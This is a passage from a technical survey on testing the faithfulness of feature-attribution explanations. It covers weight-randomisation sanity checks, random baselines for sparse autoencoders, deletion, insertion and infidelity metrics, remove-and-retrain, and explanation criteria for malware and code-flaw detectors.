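A failure can still be serious. If the explanation stays identical while the class scores change completely, it can't show why the model preferred one class to another. Partial similarity is harder to interpret, and an experimenter should first measure how far the scores moved. Accuracy is too crude a measure of that change. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ImageNet accuracy dropped to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as one layer was randomized, although much of the network was still intact.

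Binder and colleagues also suggest starting the randomisation at the input, which destroys the trained features first, so less of the old explanation should survive. *A Fresh Look* reports consistent results on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Similarity generally fell faster than in the usual order, the methods' scores moved closer together, and guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule looked much more sensitive to the weights. But these two methods are insensitive mainly to the upper layers. Randomising the first layer changes their maps immediately, so the experimenter never learns that the class decision had no influence on those maps.

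### Two repairs

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two changes to the weight test, which *A Fresh Look* examines at greater length. The changes respond directly to criticisms in the paper by Binder and colleagues, which Weber and a second member of the team had also worked on.

The smooth version of the test averages out noise before it compares anything. It makes $N$ slightly noisy copies $\hat x_i$ of the input, explains each copy for the trained network $f$ and the randomised network $\hat f$, and compares the two averages with a similarity measure $\rho$:

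$$q_{\text{smooth}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(f,\hat x_i),\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(\hat f,\hat x_i)\right)$$

The researchers recommend 50 copies because results changed little with more. They compared seven methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, this time randomising from the input upwards. As predicted, smoothing raised the similarity scores of the gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the $z^+$ rule.

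After averaging, the largest gap in structural similarity between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This is a reduction of only about a tenth, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for a small part of the differences between methods, though more noise may remain. Averaging also changes what the experimenter is testing, because an averaged gradient is SmoothGrad, not the plain gradient an analyst would see.

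The efficient version does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$q_{\text{efficient}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\ln p_b$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the explanations before and after randomisation. To compute the complexity $\xi$, the experimenter sorts the attributions into $B=100$ bins by value, and $p_b$ is the share in bin $b$. If the attributions spread evenly over 10 bins for the trained network and over all 100 for the randomised one, the complexity doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 and the score is 1. A method that outputs random numbers no longer gets the best score, because its complexity is about the same before and after randomisation and it scores about 0.

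This version produced quite different rankings from the original test. When the researchers applied it to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best throughout. The random attributions included as a control ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

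The bins record how large the attributions are but not which features receive them. If a random detector's explanation contains the same numbers as the trained detector's but assigns them to entirely different permissions, its complexity is unchanged, so the method scores 0 despite the change. Conversely, a map that keeps highlighting the same outline can score well if the values inside the outline become more varied.

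Including absent features also distorts the score. Suppose the attributions in the example with 10 and 100 bins belong to the 100 features that an app has, out of 10,000 possible features. If the 9,900 absent features always get an attribution of 0, including them lowers the score from 1 to about 0.29.

To find out whether the repairs made the test more dependable, the researchers gave each version a reliability score from 0 to 1. A version scores well if its results hold steady when the inputs or weights are disturbed slightly, and change when they are disturbed severely. One of the repaired versions had the highest score in all 16 combinations of task and explanation methods, but the margins were mostly small. On average, the efficient version scored 0.65, the smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61. These scores measure only consistency, and a consistent test can still rank the wrong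 explanations higher.

*A Fresh Look* concludes that the output of every method it examined changes to some degree under randomisation, so they all pass the yes-or-no test, including guided backpropagation, the standard example of failure. If any change counts as a pass, the test excludes almost nothing. Its usefulness depends on how large a change the experimenter requires and which layers must cause it.

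### Random models as baselines

Some recent studies instead use random models as a baseline. They compute a quality score for explanations of a trained model and of a random one, then check whether the trained model's score is better. If it isn't, the score is no evidence that the explanations have captured anything the model learned.

Research on sparse autoencoders has made particular use of this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a language model's internal activations $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $x\approx\sum_j z_jd_j$, where most $z_j$ are zero. Its encoder computes the weights $z_j$, and its decoder stores the directions $d_j$. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the model uses. A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents and does not provide attributions for individual decisions, but it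 raises the same worry that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies with random weights. A larger language model then described what activates each of 100 sampled directions, and tried to use that description to tell words that activate the direction from words that don't. A direction counted as interpretable if the larger model succeeded.

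In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. A control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared scored near chance, so the method can produce a failing score.

A simpler measurement, the range of words each direction responds to, did separate the random models from the trained ones. In the random models, a direction typically responded to one or a few words, at every layer. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in language, so the autoencoder could be describing the random network correctly. Yona and Greenfeld had made the same point about images, where a random network also responds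 to shapes. If so, the high scores would be accurate but would be little evidence of learning.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and compared a fully trained autoencoder with three restricted ones. The first had a random encoder and the second had a random decoder. In the third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained everything else as usual. The table gives their results for one common design, with about 160 directions active at a time.

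| Autoencoder | Share of activation variance reproduced | Accuracy of one direction at detecting a concept | Success at editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained one 0.90, as judged by a language model much as in the earlier study. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match the trained autoencoders is too strong. The 0.69 for detecting concepts and the 0.73 for editing facts come from different baselines, and neither achieves both. The trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reproduced variance, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing, across three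 layers in two language models.

The most successful baseline is also not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the baseline has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary concept, but a partial match may be enough for a good score. The fully random encoder and decoder are cleaner controls. They do worse on most measures, but still far better than they would if the scores were a good sign of learned concepts.

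Their artificial data support the criticism more directly, because the correct answer is known. They built activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth found 43%.

### Trained and random route planners

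In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) tested gradient attributions on neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. Afifi ranked the stops by attribution, altered the data of the top-ranked stop, and recorded how often the planner's next choice changed. As a random baseline, Afifi repeated the procedure on a planner with random weights.

| How the planner reads the map | Choice changed, trained weights | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio |
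|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| Graph network | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Graph network with specialised sub-networks | 0.47 | 0.14 | 3.5 |

Afifi takes a ratio near 1 as a warning that the explanation doesn't depend on training, and concludes that part of the attention network's attribution comes from its architecture. The trained planners have almost the same rates, so they would have looked equally good without the baseline. The differences between the ratios come almost entirely from the random planners.

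The attention network's ratio may also be low because the random planner gave several stops nearly equal probabilities, so that a trivial change could alter its choice. When Afifi altered the top-ranked stop, the log-probability of the original choice fell by 6.18 in the trained attention planner and by only 0.01 in the random one. Altering randomly selected stops as well would help show whether the choice changed because the ranking was good or because almost any alteration would change it. The same control would be useful for a malware detector, since a random network's score may also be close to the threshold.

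### Reporting the choices behind a result

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It rests on five choices that determine what an attribution means: the value function ($v(S)$ in SHAP), the reference input, the path along which integrated gradients collects gradients, the distribution LIME draws its altered inputs from, and the rule LRP uses to divide the score among units. Sarpong and Commey trace many known faults to these choices, including failures in sanity checks. One clear example is the black reference image for MNIST, which produced the shared zeros.

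A report of a weight test's result needs the same kind of detail, especially which similarity measure was used. For example, KernelSHAP's maps on the transformer ViT-B/16 clearly pass when compared by unsigned rank correlation but clearly fail when compared by histograms of brightness direction.

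## Removing the features an explanation ranks highest

A removal test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the model relies on those features, the output should change quickly. The occlusion experiment in which guided backpropagation beat the gradient was a removal test. Security researchers have their own versions, called descriptive accuracy and effectiveness.

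The most common version is the deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined in *RISE*. With a random baseline added, it has five steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as zero, and record the model's score for its original verdict.
3. Continue down the ranking until no features are left.
4. Plot the score against the share of features deleted and compute the area under the curve.
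5. Repeat with features in random order and compare the areas.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of its $d$ features are gone, and $f$ is the score as a probability, the area is

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

A small area is good because it means the score fell early. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes an example from *RISE* in which hiding about 4% of an image's pixels was enough to change the predicted class. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features from the top of the ranking down, so a large area is good.

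Petsiuk and colleagues introduced these tests alongside their own explanation method, RISE, which did well on them. RISE blanks out random parts of an image and records the classifier's scores, so it relies on the same operation as the tests.

### Four features and two rankings

A toy detector scores apps on four yes-or-no features:

$$f(x)=0.1+0.7\max(x_1,x_2)+0.1x_3+0.1x_4$$

Here $x_1$ means that the app can send text messages, $x_2$ that it can read them, $x_3$ that it starts at boot and $x_4$ that it connects to the internet. Either text-message feature is enough to add the full 0.7. An app with all four features scores 1.0.

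SHAP with an all-zero reference splits the 0.7 equally between the two text-message features, which gives the attributions (0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1) and the ranking send, read, boot, internet. Another explanation might assign all of the 0.7 to one of those two features, which gives (0.7, 0, 0.1, 0.1) and the ranking send, boot, internet, read.

| Features deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
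|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, shared credit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Deletion, single credit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Deletion, average random order | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, shared credit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Insertion, single credit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Insertion, average random order | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

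The single-credit ranking is the better one on insertion but does worse than random on deletion. A short list of features scores well on insertion if it is enough to produce the verdict, but it scores well on deletion only if removing it destroys the verdict, so it has to include both members of a redundant pair. An analyst who must justify a quarantine may prefer the list that does well on insertion, while one who wants to know what a malware author would have to hide needs the list that does well on deletion.

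Even when an attribution order clearly beats random order, it usually does so on average, not in every case. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran the deletion and insertion tests on a network that predicts grocery sales. Over 30 product series, the attribution order beat random order by a mean of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion, and both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. But their standard deviations were 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, random order would do better in about 18% of series on deletion and 27% on insertion. An analyst looking at a single alert can't tell from the average whether its explanation does worse than random order.

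### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also checks the sizes of the attributions. The experimenter draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in output that the attributions $\phi$ predict with the change that occurs:

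$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{T}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose each change deletes one of the toy detector's four features, chosen at random. Deleting either text-message feature alone leaves the score at 1.0, so the shared-credit attributions are wrong by 0.35 in two cases out of four, and their infidelity is 0.061. The single-credit attributions have an infidelity of 0.123. The attributions (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) have a perfect infidelity of 0, although they give no credit to the text-message features. If the change instead deletes all four features at once, the shared-credit and single-credit attributions both have an infidelity of 0, and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) has 0.49.

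The choice of changes therefore decides which method wins, and Yeh and colleagues prove this for several well-known methods:

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | The effect of deleting that feature alone |
| The whole input replaced by the reference input | Any attribution that sums to the change in output, as integrated gradients does |
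| Random sets of features deleted, with KernelSHAP's weights | SHAP |

Every row except the first holds once the attributions are on the scale of whole features. For some methods, this means multiplying the attributions by the input or by its difference from the reference input. Yeh and colleagues present the result as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. The result also means that a low infidelity score is weak evidence for a method if the experimenter chose the changes for which that method is optimal.

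### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that an input with some features deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is strange, whether or not the deleted features mattered. For example, deletion can produce an Android app that calls the function for sending texts but lacks the permission to do so, or a Windows program with some of its imported functions erased and its header unchanged.

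In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the original network could not use it.

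In remove-and-retrain, the alternative proposed by Hooker and colleagues, the experimenter computes an explanation for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour. The experimenter then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the explanations found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random deletion. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods this way on three image collections, with five networks for each setting.

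The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion or an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't improve them. Two variants did far better than random deletion. One squares the noisy explanations before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

These results concern the information in the data, and only indirectly the original model. Hooker and colleagues show the difference with artificial data that has 16 features, only four of which depend on the label, and a source of noise shared by all 16. Deleting the 12 uninformative features first quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held up until deletion reached the informative features. They take this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading.

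But a least-squares model fitted to such data does use the 12 uninformative features. It gives them weights that cancel the shared noise in the other four, so deleting them brings that noise back. An explanation that ranked them highly would overstate their importance, but one that gave them no importance would be unfaithful to this model. Remove-and-retrain measures whether a newly trained model can do without a feature. That helps someone choosing what data to collect, but it doesn't explain why the present detector flagged a file, which an analyst may want to know.

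If sending and reading text messages always occur together, the two features are redundant, and a retrained detector loses no accuracy when only one is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove features in several stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. The method also can't evaluate the explanation of a single file. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it has a persistent bias in favour of blurry attribution maps.

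In malware detection, the deletions could even create new clues. Suppose 60% of malicious apps and 10% of harmless ones can send texts. If the explanations rank this feature at the top for the malicious apps and at the bottom for the harmless ones, deletion removes it from the malicious apps only. In the altered data, an app that can send texts is always harmless, and the retrained detector will learn that.

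### A definition that includes training

Another remedy is to train the original model on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this part of the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models with explanations designed in, and the team includes Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on sanity checks. Their definition has two conditions:

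- Agreement: the attributions predict the effect of each alteration to within a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: training included the kind of altered input that the test uses, or explicitly prepared the model for it.

Deleting features by replacing them with zeros or arbitrary masks fails the validity condition for an ordinary model. But Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so its training inputs include texts with masked words. Developers could train a malware detector similarly by hiding random features and giving each hidden feature a value for "unknown", distinct from "absent".

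This doesn't help with a detector that is already in use, because it requires a new model. It also doesn't remove the conflict between deletion and insertion. A detector trained with hidden features could still treat two text-message features as interchangeable, and different rankings would still score best on the two tests.

The validity condition may also be too strict for security. It excludes an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every deletion if the detector never saw files with such deletions in training. Malware authors do submit files unlike the training data, so analysts also need to understand how a detector behaves on them. The condition is most useful as a warning that a fall in the score after deletion shows how the detector responds to the altered file, and that the alteration itself may have caused the fall.

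### What replaces a deleted feature

Petsiuk and colleagues started their insertion test from a blurred image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a blank canvas for a balloon. They replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour in their deletion test, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The replacement value can also favour one explanation over another. This happens with the linear detector from earlier, $f(x)=2x_1+x_2-1.5x_3-1$. The app sends texts and starts at boot but has no settings screen. Integrated gradients ranks the features as texts, boot, settings with an all-zero reference, and as texts, settings, boot with a typical harmless app as the reference. The table gives the logit before any deletion and after each one.

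| Ranking | Deleted features become zero | Deleted features take the harmless app's values |
|---|---|---|
| From the all-zero reference | 2, 0, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, −1.5 |
| From the harmless-app reference | 2, 0, 0, −1 | 2, 0, −1.5, −1.5 |

An explanation method's ranking scores best when the test replaces removed features with the values in that method's own reference input. In a linear model, for example, setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the logit by exactly $w_ix_i$, which is the feature's gradient times its input. Zeroing features also can't show that a missing settings screen affected the classification, because that feature is already zero.

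In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues report a similar switch in a trained network. They tested four explanation methods and an edge detector on a classifier for small colour photographs. Gradient times input ranked first when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, which is zero after the usual rescaling, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because it used only one network and random colours differ from the average in more ways than not being zero. It does show that a published ranking of methods can depend on the choice of replacement colour, which Tomsett and colleagues say researchers often leave unexplained. A careful experimenter would repeat the test with several replacement values, including one that no method uses as its reference.

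### Whether the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether removal tests give consistent results, using 10,000 images and three metrics. The first deletes the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the fall in the score. The second does the same starting with the lowest-ranked pixels, so a small fall is good. The third deletes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting change in the score.

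They first checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from image to image, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48 with the edge detector included and 0.37 without it, because the edge detector's consistent place in the ranking raised the figure.

The metrics also disagreed. Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first almost reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector, which uses no model, was among the best. Across images, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and the highest-first metric ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Tomsett and colleagues describe their results as an illustration from one model, not a general law. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which adapts two of their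 checks, adds that a consistent metric may still be wrong.

Some of the disagreement between tests has causes other than noise. For the toy detector with two interchangeable features, SHAP's attributions beat random order on both deletion and insertion, but their correlation with the effects of deleting each feature alone, (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), is −1. For image maps, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. It recommends deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

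In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such conflicts can arise between any two of three popular criteria: infidelity, comprehensiveness (the fall in the score after deleting the top features) and sufficiency (the fall after keeping only those features). With the top two features of the toy detector, the shared-credit ranking has better comprehensiveness (0.7 against 0.1, higher is better), but the single-credit ranking has better sufficiency (0.1 against 0.2, lower is better).

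Shanklin and colleagues argue that no criterion is correct in general, because a ranked list could mean either that the verdict depends on these features or that these features are enough for the verdict. The right reading depends on the user's purpose. Their proof shows that conflicts are possible but not how often they occur. Still, their argument is a good reason to choose the criterion before seeing the scores.

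Agreement between explanation methods doesn't solve the problem either, because the methods share assumptions and can therefore make the same errors. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied three methods to 116 internal features of the small language model GPT-2. The methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but at no more than 0.28 with the measured effects of changing the features. Part of this gap may come from the study's design, since the attributions explained a small classifier that takes GPT-2's features as input, while the measured effects were on GPT-2's own choice between "wonderful" and "awful".

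### An impossibility theorem

Removal tests compare explanations on particular inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs.
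- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a user sees only the attribution of feature $j$ and wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when that feature changes by up to $\delta$, for example that the output rises or that it falls. Let the specificity be the user's worst-case chance of being right over all models that fit the first description, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then

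$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip achieves exactly 1, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the possible models are rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, as neural networks of moderate size are.

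A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output. With a single feature, a reference of 0 and an input of 1, both $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=3x-2x^2$ go from 0 to 1, so a complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at $x=1$ the first function has slope 1 and the second has slope −1, so raising the feature slightly lowers the second function's output. Likewise, an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

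The theorem limits what a user can infer from the results of SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy its conditions. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, which leaves open how the methods do on ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on eight datasets. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the effect on the output, or whether the effect was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on the three image datasets. Small changes suit local methods.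 SHAP and integrated gradients instead divide up the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input, which may be far away, and the experiment doesn't test how well they do that.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where all the methods are reliable, or small enough changes, where the gradient is reliable. A user can also query the model repeatedly instead of using attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a group of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 queries detect sensitivity to a 5% change with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

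The theorem as stated doesn't cover yes-or-no features, such as app permissions, because they don't vary continuously. Attributions can mislead for these features too. SHAP gives each text-message feature of the toy detector 0.35, although deleting either one alone changes nothing. But testing yes-or-no features directly takes far fewer queries, since each has only one other value. For an app with 100 features, 100 extra queries measure the effect of deleting each one alone. Another 4,950 cover every pair, enough to show that the two text-message features are substitutes for each other.

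## Six criteria for explanations in security

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explanation methods in a study that first appeared in 2019 and in its final form in 2020. Descriptive accuracy (the explanation matches the detector) and sparsity (it is short enough to read) apply in any field. Completeness (an explanation is available for every file), stability (it is the same on every run), efficiency (it is ready in time) and robustness to attack matter most in security. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four detectors and recommended integrated gradients and LRP.

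### The detectors and the methods

The four detectors are rebuilt versions of published systems.

| System | Task | Input | Network | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of features, such as permissions and network addresses | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 200 units | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF documents | 135 yes-or-no features of the document's structure | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 200 units | 10,000 documents, half of them malicious | 99.4% |
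| DAMD | Android malware | An app's entire bytecode | Convolutional, six layers | 2,123 apps, 1,260 of them malicious | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Flaws in C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | Recurrent, five layers | 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them with a flaw | 90.8% |

The study left out Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation because they don't work on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. It compared three white-box methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and ε-LRP) with three black-box methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA). LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies of each input.

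The methods often disagreed. On VulDeePecker, each of the six selected a different set of ten tokens. One snippet reserves room for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it. Integrated gradients highlights `wmemset`, the call that fills the source text. LIME highlights `memmove`, the call that copies too much, and treats `wmemset` as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would find LIME's answer more plausible, but plausibility doesn't show which call the network relied on.

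### Descriptive accuracy

Descriptive accuracy is a removal test. If features 1 to $k$ are the ones that the explanation ranks highest, and $c$ is the class that the detector originally chose, then

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x)=f_c(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0)$$

As in the deletion test, the result is the area under the curve of this score, and lower is better. Deleting a feature meant setting it to 0 for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replacing an instruction with one that does nothing for DAMD, and replacing a token's vector with zeros for VulDeePecker.

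| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

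Integrated gradients has the best average, but much of its lead over LIME comes from DAMD. Without DAMD, the averages are 0.409 for integrated gradients, 0.437 for LRP and 0.469 for LIME. On VulDeePecker, LIME does slightly better than all the others.

LIME does poorly on DAMD because an app can have up to 530,000 instructions, and 500 altered copies can't determine that many coefficients. The result is therefore evidence about LIME with 500 samples. More samples might improve the result but would make LIME slower.

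SHAP's poor scores may likewise reflect estimation error more than the Shapley rule itself. In the earlier example with two interchangeable text-message features, exact Shapley values did better than random order on deletion. Exact values are also identical on every run, whereas the study's SHAP explanations varied.

The gradient and LRP score almost the same on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. This would be expected if the study ranked only the features that a file has. Those features have the value 1, so gradient times input equals the gradient, and ε-LRP is closely related to gradient times input. LRP's good result on these two systems is therefore hardly independent of the gradient's. Their scores differ on DAMD and VulDeePecker, which represent instructions and tokens as vectors of varying values.

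### Sparsity

An explanation can be accurate and still mark too many features for anyone to read. To measure this, the experimenter scales the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and makes a normalised histogram $h$ of them. The mass around zero is the share of features whose attribution is no further than $r$ from zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r)=\int_{-r}^{r}h(u)\,du,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

The summary score is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The count includes a feature with scaled attribution $a_i$ from $r=|a_i|$ to $r=1$, so the feature adds $1-|a_i|$ to the total. The area is therefore one minus the average size of the attributions, as a fraction of the largest.

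Integrated gradients averaged 0.886 over the four systems, so its typical attribution was about 11% of the largest. LRP scored 0.873 and the gradient 0.867, followed by LIME at 0.772, SHAP at 0.757 and LEMNA at 0.612. Warnecke and colleagues give an example from DAMD, using an app from the GoldDream malware family. If an analyst looks only at instructions with a scaled attribution above 0.2, LRP leaves 14 to inspect and LEMNA leaves 2,048. LEMNA's list is long because of its fused lasso penalty.

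According to the study, sparsity is useful only if the explanation is also accurate. An explanation that puts all its weight on one irrelevant feature would get a nearly perfect sparsity score.

### Empty explanations for harmless apps

Completeness here means that a method can produce a usable explanation for every possible input. The term is also used for a different property, that attributions sum to the change in output. White-box methods calculate their result directly from the network, so the study counts them as complete. Black-box methods learn from how the detector classifies altered copies of the input, so they can fail when it classifies all the copies the same way.

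The problem occurs even in the linear toy detector, $f(x)=2x_1+x_2-1.5x_3-1$, which flags an app when the logit is above 0. A harmless app that starts at boot and has a settings screen has a logit of −1.5. Deleting its features at random can give three other versions, with logits of −2.5, −1 and 0. No logit is above 0, so all four versions are labelled "harmless". Because the labels are identical, a regression fitted to them sets every coefficient to 0.

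Malicious apps rarely cause this problem, because a malicious verdict usually depends on fewer features than a harmless one. Suppose each copy keeps each feature with probability one half. If a malicious verdict requires three features together, seven in eight copies lose at least one of them and are classified as harmless. If a harmless app has 20 reassuring features and any five are enough to keep that verdict, only 0.6% of its copies are classified as malicious. Deleting features also can't add the suspicious ones that a harmless app lacks.

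Warnecke and colleagues found that a black-box method could sometimes produce a usable explanation if at least 5% of the copies fell into the opposite class. Only 31% of the harmless Drebin+ apps met this condition (the paper's appendix gives 32.6% in one place and 24.2% in another), compared with about 97% of the malicious ones. Among harmless and malicious samples together, the share that did not meet it was 66.3% for Drebin+, 44.9% for DAMD, 14.2% for Mimicus+ and 7.1% for VulDeePecker. For one harmless app, SHAP returned only zeros, while the gradient highlighted the touchscreen, the launcher and the internet permission.

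These failures occur partly because the regression fits labels. If it fits the toy detector's logits instead, it recovers the correct contributions for the harmless app, 1 for starting at boot and −1.5 for the settings screen, even though no copy changes class. Fitting the detector's scores is therefore better when an analyst can see them. But a very confident detector may give all the copies nearly the same probability, and then a method that penalises complexity can still return zeros.

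### Stability, speed and attack

Stability in this study means that an explanation stays the same when the analyst runs the method again on the same input. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of $k$ top features from two runs, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{k}$$

The table gives the average over three runs, with $k=50$ for DAMD and $k=10$ for the others.

| System | SHAP | LEMNA | LIME | Gradient, integrated gradients, LRP |
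|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.257 | 0.421 | 0.480 | 1 |
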